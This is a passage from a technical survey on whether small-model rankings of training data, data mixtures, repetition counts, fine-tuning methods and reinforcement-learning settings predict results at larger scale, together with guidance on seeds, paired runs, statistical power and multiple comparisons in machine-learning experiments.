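Laboratories also use small models to choose training data and fine-tuning methods. Rankings of training data carry over fairly well to models of about a billion parameters, but they are often wrong when datasets perform similarly, and the best number of times to repeat the data changes with model size. The evidence on fine-tuning is more limited, and the most striking reversal reported so far depends partly on how strictly the answers are graded.

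### How often does the better text collection stay better?

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections that differed in their sources, removal of duplicates and filtering of low-quality pages. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination, which makes 1,050 models. Each full run used 100 training tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. To save computing, they stopped the second and third runs early at all but the largest size.

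The team scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests. They ranked the 25 collections by average score across each collection's three largest runs and treated that ranking as correct. The scores of models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs takes about 2% as much compute as a run at 1 billion parameters.

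An 80% success rate is still useful because most mistakes are between collections that are nearly equal. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between small-model and large-model scores. Choosing the collection with the best small-model score would then achieve, on average, about 81% of the large-model gain that a perfect choice would achieve over an average collection.

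Some of the misordered pairs may be real reversals and others only noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tests for some collections. If the true scores of two such collections differed by 0.5 points on one test, averages over three runs would put them in the wrong order about 38% of the time, even at the target size. Magnusson and colleagues saw fitted trends cross frequently, but found it hard to tell true crossings from this noise.

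A scaling law could in principle predict that two data collections will swap ranks as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. The team tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating them to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size. As with architectures, extrapolation errors may cancel the benefit of knowing the trend.

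How well small models ranked the training data depended heavily on the test. Very small models gave useful rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, only unfinished runs of the largest model ranked the data better than chance. On two programming tests, small models solve so few problems that their accuracy is almost useless for ranking the data. When the researchers measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution, the share of pairs of datasets ranked correctly rose from about chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

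### A very low learning rate as a remedy

*DataDecide* chose a learning rate for each model size and used it for every data collection. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting ranking may hold only for those settings. Their experiment included two versions of one collection, one with repeated text removed more strictly than the other. The stricter version won at the higher learning rate but lost at the lower one. Batch size, weight decay and the data-to-model ratio affected rankings less than the learning rate did.

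Tuning every small model would solve the problem, but at a high cost. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Their argument starts from a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training text, g_val the gradient on the validation text and H the curvature of the validation loss, then a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

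−η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg.

The first term depends on how closely the update from the training text matches the direction that lowers validation loss. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. In an invented example, the change in validation loss at learning rate η is −1.0η + 4η² for collection A and −0.9η + 3η² for collection B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more (by 0.0096 against 0.0087). At η = 0.15, B lowers it more (by 0.0675 against 0.0600). Changing only the learning rate reverses the order, with the switch at η = 0.1.

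A very low learning rate makes the second term negligible. The remaining order could still differ from the order after full tuning, so the team compared the two on 23 collections, using more than 20,000 training runs. They tuned the large models separately for each collection and measured agreement between the small and large models' rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For small models from three families, the correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. If scores are normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that about 78% and 88% of pairs are in the right order. The first figure is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, so the learning rate may also explain part of the error there.

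The low-rate method may work less well with other data and tests. Ten of the 23 collections were different mixtures of the Pile, a large public collection, and the main score was the loss on held-out text from the Pile. The method mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, which is probably an especially good guide in this case. But rankings also improved on most of the question-answering tests. All the experiments used each text only once, so they don't show whether the method can detect harm from repetition.

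### Mixtures carry over, but repetition counts do not

A developer who has settled on the sources must still decide how much of each to use. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed 512 training runs from an earlier project called RegMix. Each run trained a model with only 1 million parameters on a random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. They fitted formulas that predict validation loss from the share x_i of each source, including

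loss = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j,

where the second sum covers pairs of sources. They then used the formulas to order 64 new mixtures on which RegMix had trained models with 1 billion parameters.

| Formula fitted to the small models | Pairs in the right order at 1 billion | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single sources only | 86% | 0.88 |
| Single sources and pairs | 94% | 0.98 |
| LightGBM, a combination of decision trees | 93% | 0.96 |

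The ranking of these mixtures held across a thousandfold difference in model size. Random mixtures can differ widely, which makes them easier to rank than 25 carefully built collections, and fitting one formula to 512 runs averages out much of the noise. The 2,016 pairs formed from the 64 mixtures are not independent measurements, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

The pair terms show that the best source to add depends on what the mixture already contains, so a ranking of single sources can mislead even at one model size. Scientific papers from the arXiv archive looked unhelpful by themselves, but the coefficient for combining them with general web text was −2.62. In a half-and-half mixture, this pair term lowers the predicted loss by 2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.66.

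The number of repetitions is much harder to choose using small models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text. The specialist text always made up 80% of training, so more passes through it also meant longer training. They ran every configuration to completion and measured the loss on new specialist text.

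Which number of passes over the training data worked better depended on model size. On Wikipedia text, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but 24 beat 36 by 0.139 nats at 80 million. On a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 by 0.104 nats at 80 million. At 520 million, 8 passes beat 16 by 0.524 nats over six pairs of runs and by 0.509 over another six with new seeds. All twelve differences had the same sign, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Going down to 4 passes made the loss worse.

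Longer training helps, but repeated text also leads a model to overfit, and this harm grows with model size. The simplest formula in the study is

L = A_N + B/√r + P · N · r,

where r is the number of passes, N the model size, and A_N a constant for each size. The loss is lowest at r = (B/(2PN))^(2/3), so a model ten times as large should see the text about 4.6 times less often.

The formula, fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, predicted that the best counts for a 200-million-parameter model would be 9.7 for medical papers and 11.4 for legal cases. The best counts tested were 11 and 12. Extending the same rule to 520 million parameters gives predictions of about 5 and 6, but the best of the seven counts tested were 8 and 12. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly each time but overestimated its size.

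Wang and Kanamori therefore recommend using the trend across several small model sizes to choose three candidates, then testing all three on the large model. At 520 million parameters, the three candidates included the best tested count for both collections. Reusing the count that was best at 80 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on the medical papers and 2.49 nats on the legal cases.

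Changing the data mixture mostly changes what a model can learn, and this seems to have similar value at 1 million and 1 billion parameters. Repeating data more also changes how much the model memorizes, and a very small model can't memorize enough to show the damage. Stronger regularization might reduce that damage and allow more passes over the data, so the best number of passes may apply only to this study's training settings.

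### What fine-tuning methods do

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer questions well, and developers mainly use three kinds of method:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good example answers.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.
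- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning and most preference methods are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning is online, meaning the model learns from new answers it keeps producing during training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. Let G be the change, since that copy, in how much higher the log-probability of the better answer is than that of the worse one. The loss is

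−log σ(β · G),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). SimPO, a 2024 variant, drops the frozen copy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. If g is the resulting difference per token, its loss is

−log σ(β · g − γ),

where γ is a margin that the better answer should win by.

### A reported jump from last place to first

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared fine-tuning methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The other two preference methods in the table are IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible marking searches the response for a number. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

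| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict marking, SimPO goes from last to first. Li concludes that model size reverses the ranking and recommends SimPO for models of at least 7 billion parameters trained in the same way.

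But SimPO's first place depends on how the answers are marked, and it could be tied for first or close to last. Under flexible marking it comes fourth, less than a point above supervised fine-tuning, and each score has a standard error of about one point. Flexible marking may be unfair to SimPO, since it can pick up a wrong number from text that follows a correct answer. But even if each method keeps the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points.

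At 3 billion parameters, whether fine-tuning helped depends on the marking. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 10.7% to 18.0% under strict marking but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under flexible marking. The strict scores at this size mostly measure whether the model follows the format.

The reversal between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is more convincing, though several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Under both kinds of marking, supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by more than 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trailed it by more than 4 at 7 billion. The flexible-marking scores for the smaller size come from Li's original runs.

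Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method and size. At this rate, supervised fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points under strict marking, so the rate may have been too low for it. Li also trained the largest models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters, but used full training for the main results at smaller sizes. Li tested the effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found almost none, but used the strict scores, which mostly reflect the format problem.

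SimPO's settings are especially suspect. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the better answer reaches the margin only when it leads by 5 nats per token, which means a probability about 150 times as high for each token. When the difference between two 100-token answers has reached 1 nat per token, DPO has almost stopped pushing them apart because its weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.00005, while SimPO's weight has only fallen from 0.62 to 0.60. SimPO therefore keeps pushing on pairs the model already orders correctly, which may have damaged the smaller models. A search over β and γ at each model size would show whether SimPO really scales differently.

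There were also fewer independent runs than it seemed. A software error put the training data in the same order whatever the seed, so repeated runs of most offline methods produced identical results. Li corrected the error and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with three seeds. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and it still ranked last. Li did not retrain the 7-billion-parameter models, so their scores in effect come from single runs.

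Five methods tied when Li compared 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Their scores lay within 0.54 points, and each had a standard error of about 0.6. Li describes this result as another inversion, since SimPO came second and DPO last. Li also trained 20 versions of preference optimization at this model size, with five seeds each. None beat DPO significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons, though one called ORPO scored 4.1 points higher. DPO's results varied by about 2.3 points between runs, so the experiment could easily have missed improvements of 2 or 3 points.

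### The best DPO settings also change with size

A fixed learning rate is a serious problem because the ranking of DPO settings can reverse. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each trained with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β. The researchers ranked the combinations by the models' scores on chat tests judged by other language models.

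Rankings correlated positively between the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (Spearman correlation 0.70) and among those with 4, 8 and 14 billion (0.48 to 0.82). But all six correlations between the two smaller models and the three larger ones were negative (−0.13 to −0.72), so settings that worked well on the smaller models tended to work badly on the larger ones.

In a wider search at 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. DPO itself gained only 176 points over the supervised model it started from, and the worst settings left the model below that starting point. Averaged over all the tests, the combination that was best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

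Each setting had only one training run, and correlations over nine settings are imprecise. At 0.6 billion parameters, the two judge models also produced different orders. The split between small and large models is therefore better established than any single correlation. It falls between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, within the range over which Li's rankings changed. Li used different models and a higher β, so these results don't apply directly to Li's, but they make unequal tuning a plausible cause of at least part of Li's reversal.

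Short runs on the target model predicted its final ranking of settings better than full runs on a smaller model. After about 30% of training, the ranking correlated with the final one at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting at that stage was also the best at the end. The ranking also depended on the preference data, since at 8 and 14 billion parameters the best of the nine combinations on one data set was the worst on another.

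### Reinforcement learning: early leaders can end lower

In Li's study, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, ahead of every offline method. At 0.5 billion parameters, its score was within error of that for supervised fine-tuning. A model can learn from a problem through reinforcement learning only if some of its answers score better than others. Li's version generated four answers per problem, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers in only 19% of groups, compared with 75% for a model that solves it 30% of the time. The method may therefore look useless on a model too weak for the training problems.

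Rankings of reinforcement-learning methods can also change with the length of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of correct answers R on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

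C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, two methods start at 0.30 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

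| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Khatri and colleagues found this pattern with batch size and answer length. Runs with small batches scored higher early on but ended lower than runs with large ones. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score.

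The ceilings from three runs of one method differed from their average by up to 0.015, so the team used 0.02 as the margin of error. Some changes had much larger effects, such as calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision, which raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final method, which combined many improvements, the same change made little difference at 8 billion parameters but helped on a much larger model, so researchers who tested only the smaller size would have had reason to leave it out.

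The forecasts were accurate when the team checked them. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that another formula, in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, often fits the early part of training equally well. They fitted both formulas to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350. A model trained on mathematics alone followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts up to about twice the fitted compute were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning.

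Ranking methods by their estimated ceilings before the curves have begun to flatten is therefore as risky as ranking architectures by their estimated floors.

The number of attempts allowed at test time can also change which model ranks higher. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, the original model was better only for a user who could generate many answers and check them.

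### When to rely on a small-scale ranking

Small models are a reasonable way to discard clearly inferior training data. Their rankings are more reliable when the candidates differ widely, when the score already varies with data quality at the small size, and when the learning rate does not favour one candidate. When candidates are nearly tied, the small-model winner is often not the best choice for the larger model, but it usually performs almost as well as the best one.

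The results on repeated training data are the clearest exception, because the wrong choice did much worse and the reversal held up over many seeds. Developers could have predicted this reversal, since overfitting was already known to depend on model size. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning on problems that a small model cannot solve. When the cause of a difference between methods changes with model size, a trend over several sizes is better evidence than a ranking at any single size.

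None of the studies covered here tuned every fine-tuning method separately at every model size, so it is still unknown how often the ranking of well-tuned methods changes with size. The DPO results show that reusing settings can hurt performance enough to reverse a ranking by itself. Comparisons on small models can at most help choose which methods to try in short, separately tuned runs on the target model.

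All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the largest in use. The studies of pretraining data used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and the comparisons of offline fine-tuning used models of up to 14 billion. Applying their rankings to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating much further than any of them tested.

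## How many repeated runs does a comparison need, and what should vary between them?

Many of the comparisons of optimizers and fine-tuning methods above used one run per method, so they can't show how much of a gap is due to chance. If the true gap is half as large as the standard deviation between runs, detecting it reliably takes about 63 runs of each method, or about 13 of each if the runs are well matched. Even with that many runs, the result can be misleading if only the seed varies, because the choice of data often affects results more than the seed does.

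### What a new seed leaves out

Bouthillier and colleagues measured sources of random variation one at a time on five tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of sentences. For each source within training, they repeated the run 200 times, varying only that source. Drawing different examples for the training and test sets caused the most variance. Changing either the initial parameters or the order of the data generally caused less than half as much.

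| Source of variation | Does a new training seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters | yes |
| Order of the training data | usually |
| Dropout and other random steps in training | yes |
| Which examples are in the training set | not if the split is fixed |
| Which examples are in the test set | not if the split is fixed |
| Result of the hyperparameter search | not if every run reuses the same settings |

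Most of the variation from drawing new data seems to come from the limited size of the test set. If a model would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly, its accuracy on random tests of 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Changing the seed doesn't reveal this variation if every run uses the same test set.

Runs that share a data split and settings also share an error, and averaging can't remove it. Suppose σ is the standard deviation between complete repetitions of an experiment, and a share f of the variance σ² comes from choices that stay fixed. The average of k runs then has a variance of

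σ² · (f + (1 − f)/k).

More runs shrink only the second term. If f is one half, 100 runs with new seeds are worth only about two complete repetitions.

Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in their experiments. When they varied only the initial parameters, averaging any number of runs was no more accurate than averaging about two complete repetitions. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the average was as accurate as one from between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. Single scores vary more in the second case, but their errors are less correlated, so averaging cancels more of them. One search followed by 100 runs also took only 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 runs with a search each.

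In language-model pretraining, a new seed can change more than it does in these tasks, because a run that passes once through part of a huge text collection sees different text when the order changes. But if the experiment compares fixed selections of text, a new seed doesn't change the selections. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), for example, compared three ways of selecting text, with three training seeds each. The same method won with every seed, but because the selected texts stayed the same, the spread between seeds covers only chance in training. Researchers should also check that the seed changes what they think it does, since a software fault like the one Li found can leave the data order identical in every run.

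### Standard errors and paired runs

The standard error of an average of n independent runs is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For the gap between two methods with n runs each, it is

√((σ_A² + σ_B²)/n).

A 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus t standard errors. The multiplier t is about 2 with many runs but rises to 4.30 with three, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation, σ.

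Pairing the runs can make the interval much narrower. Within a pair, both methods use the same data split, data order and seeds, and each new pair uses new ones. The example below uses invented accuracies for five pairs.

| Pair | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 80.1 | 79.6 | 0.5 |

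If we ignore the pairs, the interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 1.8, so either method could be better. The differences within pairs vary much less than the scores, so they give a narrower interval, from 0.1 to 0.9. Chen and Goodman gained precision in the same way, by subtracting a baseline's score in each of their ten separate runs.

If both methods have standard deviation σ and paired runs correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of one difference is

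σ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a language model on artificial sequences before ordinary text improves it. Over three seeds, the baseline's average score on a set of tests ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, but the gain over it stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The gain on a test of grammar varied more, from −0.3 to 0.9 points.

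Pairing helps only if the shared choices affect both methods similarly. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports, from tests in a simulated economy, that paired runs are no better than independent ones when their results don't correlate. For instance, the same seed gives two different architectures unrelated initial parameters, but using the same data split for both can still help. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, since it rarely does harm.

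### The number of runs

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of unpaired runs per method is about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²,

where δ is the true gap. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If σ is 1 point and δ is 0.5, this gives 63 runs. Pairing multiplies the number by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 13 pairs.

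| True gap, when σ is 1 point | Unpaired runs per method | Pairs, at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 51 |

The formula treats σ as known. Estimating it from the same runs adds about two pairs to each figure in the last column.

Some current methods need even more runs because their results vary more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points would take 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points, as large as many published gains, would take 99.

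With too few runs, a comparison misses most real gaps and overstates the ones it detects. In the example with a true gap of 0.5 points, five unpaired runs per method give a significant result only about 11% of the time. The measured gap has to exceed about 1.5 points to be significant, so any significant gap in the right direction is at least about three times the true one.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports no significant difference between its method and competing methods in one environment with five seeds, but a significant difference from every competitor with fifteen. In simulations based on the original five results, the test detected a 1.5-fold difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

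Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that A beats B in a single pair of runs. They suggest calling A better if the result is significant and the plausible range for this probability extends above 75%. They calculate that this takes 29 runs per method. However, if the scores are normally distributed and unpaired, winning 75% of the time corresponds to a gap of about 0.95σ, almost twice the gap in the example above, and detecting smaller gaps takes many more runs.

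### When five runs looked like two algorithms

Reinforcement learning is especially noisy, because an early difference in behaviour changes the experience from which a program learns. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated cheetah run. Only the seed differed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work.)

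There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. Even when all ten results come from one normal distribution, putting the five best in one group typically gives a p-value of about 0.003. The published split was therefore probably unusually uneven, and the experiment shows how misleading a comparison of five runs can be, but not how often. The experiment mattered because all the deep reinforcement-learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

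Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured this uncertainty on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. Papers usually summarized such results by the median score across the games, based on three to ten runs. The team drew small groups from the 100 runs to see how much a published median might have differed. The median often varied enough to change the conclusion, and reducing the uncertainty to an acceptable level would have taken 50 to 100 runs.

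One recommendation is to report intervals computed with a stratified bootstrap. This method resamples the runs separately for each game, recalculates the summary score thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It worked well with ten runs, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 50. The mean is 6.7, almost entirely because of the last run. The interquartile mean is 0.55, the average of the middle four. Like the median, it ignores extreme scores, but it uses more of the data, so it needs fewer runs to detect the same improvement. JumpStart's "average of the middle half of the scores" is this measure.

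The interquartile mean can also hide failures. On a single task, a method that fails completely in one run out of five could have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also plotting the whole distribution of scores. When they reanalysed published results on older benchmarks, the ranking of some algorithms depended on whether they used the median or the interquartile mean.

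The number of runs needed also depends on the kind of interval used. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), detecting a difference between two algorithms took 30 runs with a bootstrap interval and as many as 1,000 with an interval that assumes much less about the distribution of scores.

Small numbers of runs are still a problem in this field. *CRAX* (2026) ran each method with 20 seeds in eight environments and reports that the order of the methods was unclear with only three seeds. The intervals narrowed by more than half between two and three seeds and by almost half between three and five, but on most tasks they narrowed less with further seeds.

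### Noise in testing language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, a source of randomness that most older classifiers didn't have. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging many answers per question reduces only the prediction noise.

Comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers can make smaller differences detectable without adding problems. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If two typical models that solve about half of them each answer once, and the analysis compares only the overall scores, a difference has to reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between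 2 and 4.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine already-trained models with 20 random seeds each for sampling answers. On two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 problems, scores varied by about 5 to 15 points between seeds. Switching to a different computer cluster changed one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

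They then retested models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. Most of the models trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were not significantly better than the original. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its models, but in the retest on the 2024 AIME competition, these models scored 28.9, 29.7 and 31.3, compared with 28.7 for the original. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 and also improved on other tests.

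Those ten seeds changed only the answers. Each model was trained only once, so the results are stronger evidence about the released models than about the methods that produced them. Variation between training runs can be large even for big models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The model's accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change of data or training recipe in the study, but the language and length of its reasoning hardly changed between seeds. The number of runs needed therefore depends on what the researcher measures.

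When another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding more questions made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed around a score that still depended on one grader.

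Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate variation between training runs using less compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last few saved copies of a single run. The correlation was strong (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order), so one run can show which tests are noisy. Tests with a wide spread in scores between models relative to this noise were better at predicting which training data would work best for larger models.

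*What Broke & Why* warns against using variation within a run to decide how many seeds to use. This is compatible with Heineman and colleagues' result. If the standard deviation between runs were exactly twice the standard deviation within a run on every test, the two would correlate perfectly, but error bars based on a single run would be half as long as they should be. A few repeated runs are needed to find the ratio, which may be different for reinforcement learning.

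### Many comparisons

When two methods are equally good, a comparison at the 5% level gives a significant result by chance one time in 20 on average. With ten independent comparisons of this kind, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing every pair among ten methods takes 45 comparisons.

One improvement reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues may be due to chance. The model STILL-3 scored 34.7 on the 2024 competition, 6 points above the original model, and an ordinary significance test on the ten seeds gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the researchers compared nine models with the original on six benchmarks. With 54 comparisons, two or three p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if none of the models differed from the original. The researchers count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement.

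The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0011, and the unpaired example then needs about 135 runs per method instead of 63. Holm's correction gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It divides the 5% level by 45 for the smallest p-value, by 44 for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Researchers who only want to know whether any of nine new methods beats an established one need to correct for nine comparisons instead of 45.

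No correction for multiple comparisons works if the report leaves out some of the attempts. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of several runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes selecting seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem that researchers can create without noticing.

### A reversal needs its own test

Suppose A leads B by 0.6 points with little training data and by 0.2 points with a lot, with a standard error of 0.25 for each gap. The p-values are 0.02 and 0.42. It is tempting to write that A's advantage disappears as data grow, because only the first gap is significant. To find out, we have to test the change in the gap,

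(Δ₂ − Δ₁)/√(s₁² + s₂²),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two gaps and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors, assuming separate runs. The change is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.35, which gives a p-value of 0.26. The data are consistent with an advantage that stays the same.

Much larger differences in p-values can mislead in the same way. In the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and trust the second, but the two estimates are only 1.5 standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is about 1.1 of its own standard errors. The mistake is common in other sciences. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who asked whether a treatment affected the sexes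 differently ran the correct test only 29% of the time.

In machine-learning experiments, large models usually get fewer runs than small ones, so the estimated gap between two methods has a larger standard error. A gap of the same size can then be significant among small models but not among large ones, which can lead readers to conclude wrongly that the gap depends on model size.

To claim a reversal, a researcher needs evidence that A is better in one condition and B in the other. A significant change in the gap between them isn't enough, since the gap may only have narrowed or widened. If A's lead and B's lead are both significant and come from separate runs, the change in the gap will also be significant. If only one lead is significant, the researcher can claim at most that the gap changed, and only if a test of the change supports it.

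Showing that a ranking changes between conditions takes more runs than finding one gap. With σ at 1 point and no pairing, detecting a 0.5-point change in the gap with 80% power takes 126 runs per method in each condition, or 504 in all. If A really leads by 0.5 points in one condition and B by 0.5 in the other, it takes about 83 runs per method in each condition to have an 80% chance of finding both leads significant. Pairing runs with a correlation of 0.8 reduces those 83 runs to about 17 pairs per condition, or slightly more if σ is unknown. Where possible, researchers should also pair across conditions, by calculating the change in the gap within each repetition and then averaging these changes.

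### When only one large run is affordable

Some gaps are too large for variation between seeds to explain. After one pass through 100 million tokens, for example, the diffusion model described earlier had a loss 3.6 nats higher than the autoregressive model's. Most gaps between good methods are much smaller, yet *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes independent repeat runs as uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale of up to 3.1 billion parameters.

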